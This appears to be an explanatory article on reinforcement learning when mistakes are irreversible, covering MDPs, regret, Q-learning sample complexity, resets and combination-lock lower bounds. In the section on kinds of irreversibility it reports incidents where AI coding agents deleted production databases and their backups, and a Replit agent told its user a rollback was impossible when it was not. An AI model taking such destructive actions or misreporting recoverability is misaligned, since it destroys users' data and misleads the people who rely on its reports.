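# Safe learning for AI agents when mistakes cannot be undone

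## What changes when a mistake cannot be undone?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent usually starts with little information about what its actions do. It tries some, receives a numerical score after each, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in board games, video games and simulated physics, where a failed attempt uses some computing time and the next one starts afresh. Agents working in firms or running infrastructure can seldom start afresh. If an agent deletes a customer record, pays the wrong account or burns out a pump, the damage remains after the attempt ends, and the agent and its owner have to carry on from there.

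### The parts of the model

Suppose an agent maintains a company's database, which is always in one of three *states*: working, degraded (slow, with some requests failing) or lost. Every hour the agent chooses an *action*, receives a *reward* and observes the database's next state. When the database is degraded, the agent can patch the fault, which is slow but safe, or rebuild the storage, which is quick but occasionally destroys the data. The figures in this example are invented.

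| State | Action | State an hour later | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Keep running | Working 98%, degraded 2% | 1 |
| Degraded | Patch | Working 10%, degraded 90% | 0.5 |
| Degraded | Rebuild | Working 90%, lost 10% | 0.5 |
| Lost | Anything | Lost 100% | 0 |

A table like this describes a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, actions and rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always patch".

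How far ahead the agent should look is a separate choice. The *horizon*, written H, is the number of steps over which consequences count. Many models instead multiply a reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps. If each step is an hour and γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 hours, and a reward of 1 every hour forever has a total value of 100.

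Games break this stream of steps into *episodes*, each with a beginning and an end. A *reset* between episodes returns the environment to an earlier or chosen state so that the agent can try again. For example, a chess program gets a fresh board after each loss. The company's database runs continuously, without episodes.

### One turn of the cycle

The agent observes the state, acts, observes the reward and the next state, revises its estimates, and repeats the cycle. Each action also affects what the agent will observe next. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) places this feedback loop at the centre of how robots operate.

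*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling and colleagues, points out that the agent is told the immediate reward and the next state, but not which action would have been best in the long run. To find out, it has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions other than the one that currently looks best. A common rule is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. This is harmless in a video game, but in the database example the random action could be rebuilding the storage.

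A simple way to revise the estimates is to keep one number Q(s, a) for each state and action, the total discounted reward that the agent expects from there on. After each step the agent moves that number part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · (best Q in the next state) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. Suppose that after several lucky rebuilds, the estimated value of rebuilding a degraded database is 90, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The next rebuild destroys the data. The reward was 0.5 and the value of the "lost" state is 0, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 90 to 0.5, to about 81. The correction is sound, but the agent will never use this estimate again, because the database will never return to the degraded state.

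This is *model-free learning*, in which the agent learns values or a policy directly from experience and never estimates how the environment works. In *model-based learning*, the agent tries to fill in the table itself. If two of twenty rebuilds ended in loss, it enters 10% in that row, and it can then calculate a good policy without touching the database. Gammelli and colleagues describe current systems called world models, which do this on a much larger scale by learning from images and video to predict how an environment will develop. An agent can rehearse a dangerous action in its model any number of times, but it still needs a source of information about what that action does.

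### What learning costs

*Sample complexity* is the number of interactions an agent needs to find, with high probability, a policy within a stated error ε of the best one. *Regret* is the reward the agent loses while learning, compared with a reference policy that starts from the same state. Suppose two agents each need 1,000 hours of practice to settle on patching, but one destroys forty practice databases in that time and the other destroys none. They have the same sample complexity, but the agent that destroyed the databases has higher regret.

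*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) defines sample complexity and regret precisely for agents that learn in episodes. Let Δₖ be the gap between the best achievable expected reward in episode k and the expected reward of the policy the agent used. In the paper, a sample-complexity guarantee (PAC, for "probably approximately correct") limits the number of episodes in which Δₖ exceeds ε. Regret after T episodes is the sum Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T. An episode whose gap barely exceeds ε and one that wipes out the data each add one to the PAC count, whereas regret adds the full gap for each. But regret can't distinguish a few large losses from many small ones. In the paper's example of drug treatment, a few patients with severe complications and many with mild side effects can produce the same total.

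The episodic setting limits how much the agent can lose from a mistake. Each episode lasts H steps, each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the next episode begins from a fresh starting state, so the agent can lose at most H in any episode. Without the reset, this limit no longer applies. A policy of always patching earns about 0.92 an hour in the long run, so an agent that loses the database in its first week falls behind that policy by that much every hour for as long as the company would have kept using the database.

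Whether regret reflects an irreversible mistake depends on where the comparison starts. Some definitions compare the agent's performance with the best possible performance from the states the agent has reached. An agent that has lost its database performs perfectly by that standard, since every action now earns 0. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that this standard doesn't count the very errors that matter, so they start the agent and the reference policy in the same state. In their view, a good final policy is of little use if the agent did irreparable damage while finding it.

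The usual aim in online learning theory is for average regret per step to shrink towards zero. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note that an agent can meet this aim and still make very harmful mistakes, provided they are rare enough. For irreparable harm they use a stricter score, which multiplies together the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent with a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each of 100 steps has an excellent average, but only about a 37% chance of reaching the end without one.

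### Three kinds of irreversibility

Here, an action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier situation, or if restoring it would involve significant expense, effort or harm. This definition covers cases that need different precautions.

Some mistakes cannot be undone at all. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an essay on recovery from the errors of AI agents, gives the digital example of a file permanently deleted from a local disk with no backup. A physical example is a self-driving car that crashes and kills its passenger, because the death is permanent even if the owner can replace the car.

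In other cases the mistake can be undone, but somebody has to pay for the recovery. In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, let Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code manage his cloud servers through Terraform, a tool that creates and removes infrastructure according to a file recording what exists. Fortune (2026) reported that the root cause of the trouble was a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The file was still on the old machine, so Terraform had no record of the live system and began to create duplicates. When Grigorev fetched the old file, the agent put it in place and then tried to clear away the duplicates by running the command that destroys everything the file lists. Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that this deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with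 the automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it after 24 hours. Paying for faster support added about 10% to his cloud bill.

Similarly, a robot arm that pushes its workpiece off the table cannot reach the floor to retrieve it, but a technician can pick it up. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) studies agents that cannot get out of certain states by themselves and need a person to reset the environment. Each reset takes more of that person's attention.

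The third possibility is that the system comes back but other people have already seen the result or relied on it. Vanlightly gives the example of an email that the wrong person has read. A waterworks can flush a tank after a dosing error, but it cannot recall the water that households have drunk. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 made a single call to the cloud provider Railway that deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the founder then spent hours with customers, reconstructing their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported, but this could not undo the hours of emergency work. An MDP with only the three database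 states would treat the recovery as a complete return to "working", because it leaves the customers out of the state.

None of these agents was learning by reinforcement when it did the damage, so the cases are not evidence of how such learning goes wrong. They do show that it can be hard to tell at the time which kind of irreversibility one is facing. Grigorev faced the possibility of permanent loss until Amazon found the copy. The first reports on PocketOS described months of bookings as gone. In another case that Vanlightly describes, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's production database and then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. An agent's judgement that a state is beyond repair is weak evidence, and its judgement that an action is safe is presumably weak evidence too.

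### The same agent with a backup

A *trap* is a set of bad states that no later action can leave. In the table, "lost" is a trap because the database stays lost whatever the agent does. Whether a state is a trap depends on whose actions the model includes. For example, the floor is a trap if the model includes only the robot arm's actions, but just an inconvenience if a technician can also act.

Now suppose the company starts keeping a copy of its data in a separate account. This changes the last row of the table. In "lost", the agent can now restore the database, which leads back to "working" with a reward of −20, roughly the loss from a day without service. The agent has the same program, estimates and habits of exploration as before, but the best policy has changed. Starting from a degraded database with γ = 0.99, always patching is worth about 88 with or without the backup. Always rebuilding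 is worth about 75 without the backup and 92 with it, so the backup makes rebuilding the better choice.

Railway made a change of this kind after the PocketOS incident. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the call the agent used deleted data immediately, with no undo, while the same deletion on Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours. The call now has the same delay, so an agent that repeated the mistake would no longer delete the data immediately. A backup, however, helps only if it survives the action that destroys the data. Grigorev's snapshots disappeared from his account along with the database they were meant to protect.

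These calculations assume that a rebuild has a 10% chance of destroying the database, but a learning agent does not know that figure. Without a backup, rebuilding beats patching only if the chance of loss is below about 4%, and telling 4% from 10% by trial takes dozens of rebuilds. If the true figure is 10%, the agent has only about a 4% chance of completing thirty rebuilds with the data intact, and the first loss ends the experiment. With a backup, thirty rebuilds at that risk destroy the database three times on average, and each loss forfeits the equivalent of about 21 hours of normal service, but the agent ends up with a usable estimate.

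Avoiding every untried action does not solve the problem either, because one of them may be much better than anything the agent does now. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that an untried action could lead to paradise or to disaster, and that an agent that learns only by trying cannot predict which. Theorists have expressed this difficulty in formal proofs. It leaves open how an agent can learn what an action does when trying it may be disastrous.

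## How many trials does model-free reinforcement learning need?

We assume for now that a failed trial wastes only time, so the agent can destroy as many practice databases as it likes. The number of trials it needs depends on the size of the problem, the accuracy it has to reach and the horizon. For problems small enough to write out as a table, theorists can say fairly precisely how this number grows and how many more trials an agent needs if it learns without a model. For larger problems, the answer depends on what the agent can assume about states it has never visited.

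### The Q-learning update

The update rule in the previous section belongs to *Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989 and which is still among the most widely used model-free algorithms. Its parts are easier to see in a rearranged form:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and a *target*, the expression in square brackets. As before, r is the reward, and the maximum is the highest entry for the next state s′ across all actions a′. That entry is also an estimate, so an error in one state's row of the table spreads to the rows for states that lead to it. Because the target uses the maximum, the table estimates what the agent could earn by acting as well as possible from the next step on, even if it acts at random while it learns.

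The number of updates needed depends strongly on the learning rate α. A natural choice is α = 1/t at the t-th update, which gives a plain average. For a state that always leads back to itself, the error in its value then shrinks in proportion to t^−(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 halving the error takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as many updates. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) lists an early bound with a factor of this size among previous results. Letting α fall more slowly, as 1/(1 + (1−γ)t), removes this factor.

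### What a sample-complexity theorem guarantees

For an MDP with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, a typical theorem gives a number of samples after which, with probability at least 1−δ, every entry in the agent's table is within ε of the true optimal value. The user chooses the error ε and the failure probability δ. The guarantee holds for every such MDP, including any designed to be difficult. A method is *minimax optimal* if no other method has a better guarantee on the hardest cases.

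A sample here is one observation of where an action leads. Most of the theorems assume that the learner gets its samples from a *generative model*, a program that takes any state and action and returns a randomly drawn next state. The learner can call this program as often as it needs to. In *synchronous* Q-learning, the learner draws one sample for every state and action in each round and updates the whole table at once. The database agent would have to put a database into the degraded state, rebuild it, record the result, and then start again from a degraded database, even if the last rebuild destroyed the data. This is possible in a simulator but not on a company's live system.

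### Where the horizon comes in

A model-based learner can sample every state and action equally often and then plan with the observed frequencies. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, showed that this takes on the order of

S · A / ( (1−γ)³ ε² )

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. The factor SA is there because the learner has to try every action in every state. The factor 1/ε² is familiar from opinion polls, where halving the error takes four times as many respondents.

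An earlier analysis of the same algorithm gave the fourth power of the effective horizon rather than the third, because it allowed the value of the next state to vary across its entire range, from 0 to 1/(1−γ), at every step. But the total discounted reward along any one path never exceeds 1/(1−γ), so the variations cannot all be that large. Azar and colleagues proved that the variance of the total reward follows a recursion much like the one for the value itself, which limits the variance accumulated over the whole future to 1/(1−γ)². With n samples of each state and action, the error then shrinks as (1−γ)^−1.5/√n rather than (1−γ)^−2/√n, and solving for n gives the third power.

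In 2020, the best bounds on the number of samples Q-learning needs grew with the fifth power of 1/(1−γ). Li and colleagues lowered this to the fourth power, S·A/((1−γ)⁴ε²), and then proved that plain synchronous Q-learning cannot do better. The extra factor of 1/(1−γ), compared with the best possible algorithm, therefore comes from Q-learning itself rather than from a loose analysis.

The proof uses an MDP with only four states. In one state, the agent chooses between two identical actions. Each gives a reward of 1 and usually leaves the agent where it is, but occasionally moves it to a state where it receives no reward from then on. With γ = 0.99, both actions are worth exactly 75. The agent's estimates of this value contain random errors, and the maximum in the Q-learning target picks the higher estimate. If each estimate is independently 70 or 80 with equal probability, the higher one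 is 80 three times out of four and averages 77.5. Q-learning uses this overestimate in its next target, usually for the same state, so the error compounds.

Changing the learning rate α does not help enough. If α is very small, the agent's initial guesses linger, and if it is large, each update lets in too much noise. Q-learning works best between these extremes, but the overestimation remains there. Li and colleagues found that when each state has only one action, and so nothing to maximise over, the number of trials the same update needs grows with only the third power of the effective horizon. This is good evidence that the maximisation is what makes Q-learning need more trials.

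### Removing the extra factor

*Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (Wainwright, 2019) removed the extra factor by making each update less noisy. Much of the noise in an ordinary update comes from which outcome happens to be sampled, and would remain even if the table were correct. Suppose the database agent values a working database at 90 and a lost one at 0. Whenever it samples a rebuild, the target is about 89 higher if the rebuild succeeds than if it fails.

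Wainwright's method works in rounds. At the start of a round, the learner freezes a copy of its table and uses a large batch of samples to estimate the average target under that copy. For every new sample after that, it calculates the target twice, with the current table and with the frozen one, and updates as follows:

Q ← (1 − α) · Q + α · [ target with Q − target with frozen Q + batch average ]

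If the frozen copy values a working database at 88 and the current table values it at 90, the difference between the two targets is about 2 after a successful rebuild and 0 after a failed one, so chance changes the update by about 2 instead of 89. When the round ends, the improved table becomes the next frozen copy. This reduces the sample count's dependence on the horizon to the third power, up to a logarithmic factor, and the learner still doesn't estimate any transition probabilities.

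Small errors in estimated values can lead the agent to choose a slightly worse action at every step, and these losses add up over the horizon. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) notes that extracting a good policy from estimated values would ordinarily make the number of samples needed grow faster with the horizon. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023) addresses this by running Wainwright's algorithm with a longer final round when the user needs a policy.

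### A worked count

For example, a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 combinations of state and action. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and values can be as high as 100, so ε = 1 means an accuracy of 1% of the range.

| Method | Power of the horizon | Samples | Time at a million samples a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 3 | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |
| Plain Q-learning | 4 | 10¹² | 11.6 days |
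| Variance-reduced Q-learning | 3 | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |

In a fast simulator, the difference between the methods is an inconvenience. An agent that makes one decision an hour in a real system would need over a million years to reach even the smaller count.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which make a large difference here. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, give explicit constants for the model-based method. Their theorem guarantees a policy within 1 of the best, with a 5% chance of failure, after about 2 × 10¹⁴ samples. Their lower bound for the same task is about 1.4 million samples. The true requirement could lie anywhere between the two, so the table is a guide to how the methods compare on hard problems but a poor forecast of how long any of them would run.

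The third-power formula also describes a worst case. For the database example, which has four combinations of state and action, it gives four million samples. An agent that knows the other rows needs only the few dozen rebuilds mentioned earlier, because it is choosing between only two options with very different values. The formula has to cover much harder problems. In those that Azar and colleagues used for their lower bound, states nearly always lead back to themselves, so a tiny error in one probability compounds over the whole horizon.

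The main recent advance refines this theory. Earlier bounds for the model-based method either contained extra logarithmic factors or held only for some values of ε. Zurek and Chen removed both limitations and proved a lower bound that matches up to a constant, for learners that fix in advance how often to sample each action. They also report gaps in the proof of an often-cited 2013 lower bound by Azar and colleagues. The third power does not depend on that proof, since a 2020 result by Feng and colleagues gives the same power even for learners that adapt their sampling as they go.

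Zurek and Chen's other result concerns agents that maximise average reward per step, without discounting. The sample count is then on the order of SAD/ε², where the *diameter* D replaces the horizon. D is the expected time to get from one state to another by the quickest policy, for the pair of states that is furthest apart. For the database with a backup, D is 510 hours, the average time to get from a working database to a lost one if the agent rebuilds at every opportunity. Without the backup, the agent cannot leave the "lost" state, so D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

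### Learning along a single path

An agent without a generative model has to reach a state before it can try an action there. Li and colleagues extended their analysis to Q-learning from one continuous stream of experience gathered under a fixed policy. The fourth power of the horizon remains, but 1/μ replaces SA, where μ is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on the rarest combination of state and action. A smaller term accounts for the time it takes for the starting state to stop affecting which states the agent visits. If the rarest combination comes up once in a million steps, the count for the worked example rises from 10¹² to 10¹⁴.

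For the database without a backup, μ is zero, so the theorem gives no finite number of trials. If the agent sometimes rebuilds, it will eventually lose the data and stay in "lost", and its share of time in every other state will approach zero. If it never rebuilds, it gets no samples of rebuilding.

An agent can direct its own exploration instead of following a fixed policy. A standard method adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. The agent then takes the action with the highest total, and either earns a good reward or learns that the total was too high. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin and colleagues (2018) studied Q-learning with such bonuses in episodic tasks and measured its success by regret.

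*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) compares the known model-free and model-based algorithms for tasks without episodes. Double Q-learning, a model-free algorithm by Liu and Su, has regret after T steps on the order of √(SAT)/(1−γ)^2.5. He and colleagues' own algorithm, which keeps a running estimate of the transition probabilities, reaches √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5, which they prove is the best possible apart from logarithms. At γ = 0.99, this makes the model-based guarantee 100 times better. Because regret grows with the square root of T, the model-free algorithm needs 10,000 times as many steps to guarantee the same average regret. This comparison applies only to very long runs. In the worked example, the bound of He and colleagues takes this form only after roughly 10¹⁹ steps.

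Another measure counts the steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best policy from its current state. On this measure, a later model-free algorithm by Zhang and colleagues matches the third-power lower bound when ε is small enough, according to the comparison by He and colleagues. Model-free learning can therefore also approach the limit when the agent explores for itself, though so far only for small ε.

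All of these online guarantees leave out irreversible mistakes. He and colleagues measure regret from whichever state the agent has reached, which is open to the objection described earlier. They acknowledge that without a restart, the agent may get stuck in bad states within its first few steps, and then neither low regret nor a low count of bad steps ensures that it learns a good policy. They call this a fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs.

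### Is model-free learning inefficient?

In small problems, the excess data for which model-free learning is often criticized amounts to one or more factors of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). With a generative model, plain Q-learning needs more samples than necessary by one such factor, which variance reduction removes. The difference hardly matters when the horizon is short. The factor is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

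Model-free methods also need less memory, which sample counts don't measure. In the worked example, Q-learning stores 10,000 values, while a full table of transition probabilities has 10 million entries. When memory is limited and the simulator takes little compute to run, a designer might reasonably accept the additional samples.

When states are continuous, the gap between model-free and model-based learning can grow with the dimension of the state. A standard test case is the linear quadratic regulator, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, describe a family of such systems in which common model-free methods need more samples than a simple model-based one, by a factor at least proportional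 to the state dimension. For a machine with 50 sensor readings, that is a factor on the order of 50 or more. A plausible reason is that a model-based learner observes how all 50 readings change at each step, whereas a model-free learner extracts much less from the same step. As with the horizon factors, a designer could in principle make up the difference with more practice.

### Why tables do not scale

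The number of states in a table grows exponentially with the number of things the table describes. If a plant has 30 pumps, each either working or broken, it has 2³⁰ possible states, just over a billion. With 10 actions and the same γ and ε as before, the third-power formula gives about 10¹⁶ samples. If the state includes a temperature or a pressure, the agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so a table is useless.

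The alternative is *function approximation*, in which the agent fits a formula, often a neural network, to the states it has visited and uses it to estimate the values of states it has not. This works only if the visited states are informative about the unvisited ones, and different methods make different assumptions about how the two are related.

One mild assumption is smoothness: nearby states have similar rewards and consequences. Zhao and Lai (2023), in *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors*, analyse a form of Q-learning that estimates the value of a state by averaging over the most similar states in its data. They also assume that the agent tries every action with at least some minimum probability in every state. For bounded state spaces, they further assume that the agent can get from any state to near any other within a fixed number of steps, which rules out traps.

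Under these assumptions, learning from a complete record of past experience takes on the order of 1/(ε(1−γ))^(d+2) samples, where d is the number of dimensions of the state. Halving the error ε therefore takes 16 times as much data if the state has two dimensions, about 4,000 times as much if it has ten, and about four million times as much if it has twenty. No algorithm could improve the dependence on ε, because estimating an arbitrary smooth function from independent samples already requires the number of samples to grow at this rate. The growth is exponential in d because the function is assumed only to be smooth, and a learner that builds a model of an arbitrary smooth environment has to estimate such functions too.

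Linear formulas and neural networks assume more, because they restrict the agent to value functions of a particular form. This can greatly reduce the data needed if the true values have roughly that form. Zhao and Lai point out that if they do not, the error may never reach zero, even with unlimited experience. Neural networks have done very well in practice, but theorists do not have comparable guarantees for them.

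Some problems have no structure to exploit. An example is a control panel on which an agent has to make 40 two-way choices in a row, and exactly one of the 2⁴⁰ sequences starts the machine. Every other sequence does nothing, even if only the last choice is wrong. The agent has to try half of the sequences on average, about 550 billion, to find the right one. Building a model doesn't help, because each failure rules out only the sequence that was tried. If a light came on after every correct choice and the agent could redo the wrong ones, 80 choices would always be enough.

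## What do resets give a learner in games and simulators?

The control panel with a light is easy because the agent can redo a wrong choice. A simulator allows this for a whole environment, since whoever runs the program can save its memory and reload it later. How much the agent gains depends on which states it can return to and whether it can recognise them.

### Where an attempt can begin

Theorists classify a learner's access to its environment mainly by where it may start each attempt. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) describes the forms of access below, and the right-hand column applies them to the database agent.

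| Access | Where an attempt can begin | For the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Only at the usual start | Every attempt begins with a fresh, working database |
| Local simulator | At the usual start or any state already seen | The agent can save a snapshot at any moment and reload it |
| μ-resets | At the usual start or a state drawn from a given distribution μ | An engineer supplies a stock of prepared snapshots, and the agent gets one at random |
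| Generative model | At any state the learner names, for one action | The agent specifies any condition of the database and sees what one action does |
| Hybrid resets | Anywhere that a local simulator or μ-resets allow | The agent has the engineer's stock and its own snapshots |

Even online learning, in this sense, includes a reset after every attempt. A company's live database stays in whatever condition the agent leaves it, so it gives a learner less than any setting listed in the table.

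An agent with a generative model can do everything that a local simulator allows, and an agent with a local simulator can always choose to start from the beginning. μ-resets also give the agent information about which states to explore. A local simulator can return the agent only to states it has already reached, whereas μ may include states that the agent would take a very long time to find. A generative model lets the agent query any state, but the agent still has to work out which of perhaps billions are worth querying.

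How useful μ is depends on its coverage. If a good policy has a 10% chance of being in a certain state at step 5, and μ starts the agent there 2% of the time, the ratio is 5. The *concentrability coefficient* is the largest such ratio across all the states, steps and policies under consideration. It is infinite if μ leaves out a state that one of the policies reaches. *Coverability* is the lowest coefficient that any choice of μ could achieve, so it depends only on the environment and the policies. The learner need not know which μ achieves it.

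### A lock with twenty stages

The standard test case is the *combination lock*, which resembles the control panel with a light. The one here has 20 stages, each with two buttons. The correct button takes the agent to the next stage, and the wrong one takes it to a dead end, where it stays until the attempt is over. The agent receives a reward only if all 20 presses are correct.

Suppose a game has 20 stages, and at each one the agent must press the correct one of two buttons or start over. An agent that presses at random finishes about once in a million attempts (2²⁰). If it can save the furthest stage it has reached and try again from there, it needs two tries per stage on average, or 40 in all. If it also remembers which buttons have failed, the average total falls to 30.

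Even without saved stages, an agent can start from the beginning, repeat the correct presses it remembers and then try a new one. Each wrong guess uses up an attempt but reveals the right button, so the agent opens the lock in 11 attempts on average and 21 at most. The exploration bonuses described earlier produce roughly this behaviour.

The next table counts single presses, with 20 presses in every attempt that starts from the beginning.

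| Method | Average presses | At a million presses a second | At one press an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from the start | 21 million | 21 seconds | 2,400 years |
| With memory, from the start | 220 | Under a millisecond | 9 days |
| With memory, from the furthest stage | 30 | Under a millisecond | 30 hours |

Either memory or saved stages alone eliminates nearly all of the presses that random play needs to open the lock. The agent needs an average of 40 presses with saved stages alone, 220 with memory alone, and 30 with both. In a fast simulator, it needs neither for a lock this short, because random play takes only 21 seconds. At one press an hour, it needs at least one of them.

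Saved stages matter more when the environment is noisy. Suppose the lock has 100 stages and one in ten correct presses jams, which also sends the agent to the dead end. An agent that already knows the first 99 buttons gets past them only once in about 34,000 attempts, but if it has saved stage 100, it can go straight there. Restoring stages helps the agent learn the combination, but it doesn't make the lock more reliable, so even a perfect policy will almost always fail when it has to open the lock from the beginning.

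All the methods except random play from the start assume the agent can tell the stages apart. Otherwise, it cannot know which stage is the furthest or which buttons it has already tried there.

### Repeating the same action from the same state

A local simulator also has a benefit unrelated to reaching distant states. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) studies environments too large for a table, where the learner has to find a good value function in a set of candidates. The learner can check each candidate for consistency. As in Q-learning, an action's value should equal the average of its target, which is the reward plus the best value in the next state. The difference between the action's value and that average is the *Bellman error*.

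The obvious test, adding up the squared errors seen in the data, can favour the wrong candidate. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 100 or one worth 0, so the action is worth 50. Candidate A has all three values right. Candidate B also values the action at 50, but values the two states at 75 and 25. On any single trial, A appears to be wrong by 50, which gives a squared error of 2,500. B is wrong by 25 at the action and by another 25 when the state's true worth is revealed, for a total squared error of 1,250. B therefore looks better, however many single trials are collected.

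A learner cannot separate a candidate's error from the randomness of the outcome with only one trial. An unbiased estimate of the squared error needs two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, so theorists call this the *double-sampling problem*. In a large environment, an agent that always starts from the beginning may never see the same state twice.

With a local simulator, the learner can return to the state and repeat the action any number of times. If it averages 100 outcomes before squaring, A's expected error falls from 2,500 to 25. B's error at the action also falls, to about 6, but its error of 625 at the next state remains, so the learner now chooses A.

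Mhammedi and colleagues built this into an algorithm called SimGolf. In each round, SimGolf picks the candidate that predicts the most reward from the start and plays one attempt with that candidate's policy. It then returns to each state along the way and samples many more outcomes of the action it took there. It discards candidates whose total squared error is too large and begins the next round with the rest. If a candidate is over-optimistic, either its policy turns out to be good or the data collected with that policy eliminates the candidate.

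Earlier methods without a local simulator could correct for the randomness only by assuming *Bellman completeness*. This means that updating any candidate in the set by one step, even a wrong candidate, gives a function that is also in the set. The assumption is awkward in practice because adding a good candidate to the set can break it. SimGolf needs only low coverability and a set that contains the optimal value function.

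To come within ε of the best policy, SimGolf needs on the order of

H⁵ · C² · log(|Q|/δ) / ε⁴

samples, where C is the coverability, |Q| the number of candidates and δ the probability of failure. With H = 20, C = 4, ε = 0.1 and a logarithm of 20, this is about 10¹³, far more than the million attempts that random play needs to open a lock of the same length. The advantage comes with longer horizons. Doubling H multiplies the SimGolf bound by 32, but it multiplies the cost of guessing a 20-stage lock by a million.

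The result also covers problems for which earlier methods had no general guarantee, such as a robot whose camera picks up passing traffic that the robot cannot influence. But SimGolf is impractical because nobody knows how to efficiently search a large set for the most optimistic candidate. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm, RVFS, which needs less computation but stronger assumptions. It keeps a list of states to return to and adds a state whenever its value estimates fail a test there.

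The local simulator has also not been proven necessary. Mhammedi and colleagues only conjecture that online learning cannot succeed under the same weak assumptions, and Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari still listed the question as open in 2025.

### A lock in disguise

Some learners start with a set of candidate policies instead of value functions, and try to find the best policy in the set. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, used a disguised version of the combination lock to show that such a learner may need an exponential number of trials even with resets.

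In the disguised lock, the agent sees an image instead of the stage number. The image is drawn at random from an enormous collection specific to the agent's current stage, or to the dead end if the agent is there. No two collections share an image, so someone who knew the collections could always tell where the agent was, but the agent does not know them and almost never sees the same image twice.

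Saving and restoring now helps very little. The agent can return to the first stage and press the other button, but either button leads to an unfamiliar image. To find out whether an image is on the correct path, the agent has to reach the reward, which means guessing all the remaining buttons correctly. After the first press of a 20-stage lock, 2¹⁹ sequences are still possible.

A generative model does not help either, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave the dead ends far more images than the correct stages. With 20 stages, each correct stage after the first has about a million images and the dead end at the same step has about a trillion, so an image chosen at random almost certainly belongs to a dead end. They proved that, for deterministic algorithms that must choose a policy from the given set, the number of samples needed on locks of this kind grows exponentially with the horizon.

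The coverability of this lock is only 2, so a good μ exists, but the agent cannot find it. SimGolf would not solve this problem. To be sure of including the right value function, its set of candidates would have to allow for every way of assigning images to stages, and even the logarithm of the number of possible assignments is exponential in the horizon.

More generally, a learner can try random sequences of actions, test every policy in its set, or fill in a table of states and actions. According to Li's thesis, in the worst case even a learner with a generative model cannot do better than whichever of these methods needs the fewest samples. In the disguised lock, all three need many samples.

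If somebody gives the agent a good μ, the disguised lock becomes easy. The agent starts from images of the last stage, learns which button gives a reward more often, and then does the same for the stage before. *Policy Search by Dynamic Programming* (PSDP), a classical algorithm, works backwards in this way. Its guarantee depends on *policy completeness*, which means that whatever policy the agent follows later, the set of policies must contain one that chooses the best action now.

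To defeat this approach, Krishnamurthy and colleagues added decoy stages. μ includes these stages, but the agent can never reach them from the real start. The decoys have the same correct buttons as the real stages, except that the last one is reversed. Half of the time, the dead end now gives a reward of 1. The table shows the average reward when the agent starts from μ and plays to the end.

| Where μ starts the agent | Probability | All remaining presses correct | Only the last press wrong | An earlier press wrong |
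|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real stage | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Decoy stage | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Dead end | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Overall average | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When the agent starts from μ, every sequence of buttons earns the same reward on average, so the agent learns nothing about the combination. It must guess from the real start instead, which again takes a number of attempts exponential in the horizon. The concentrability coefficient is only 6, so the difficulty is not due to poor coverage.

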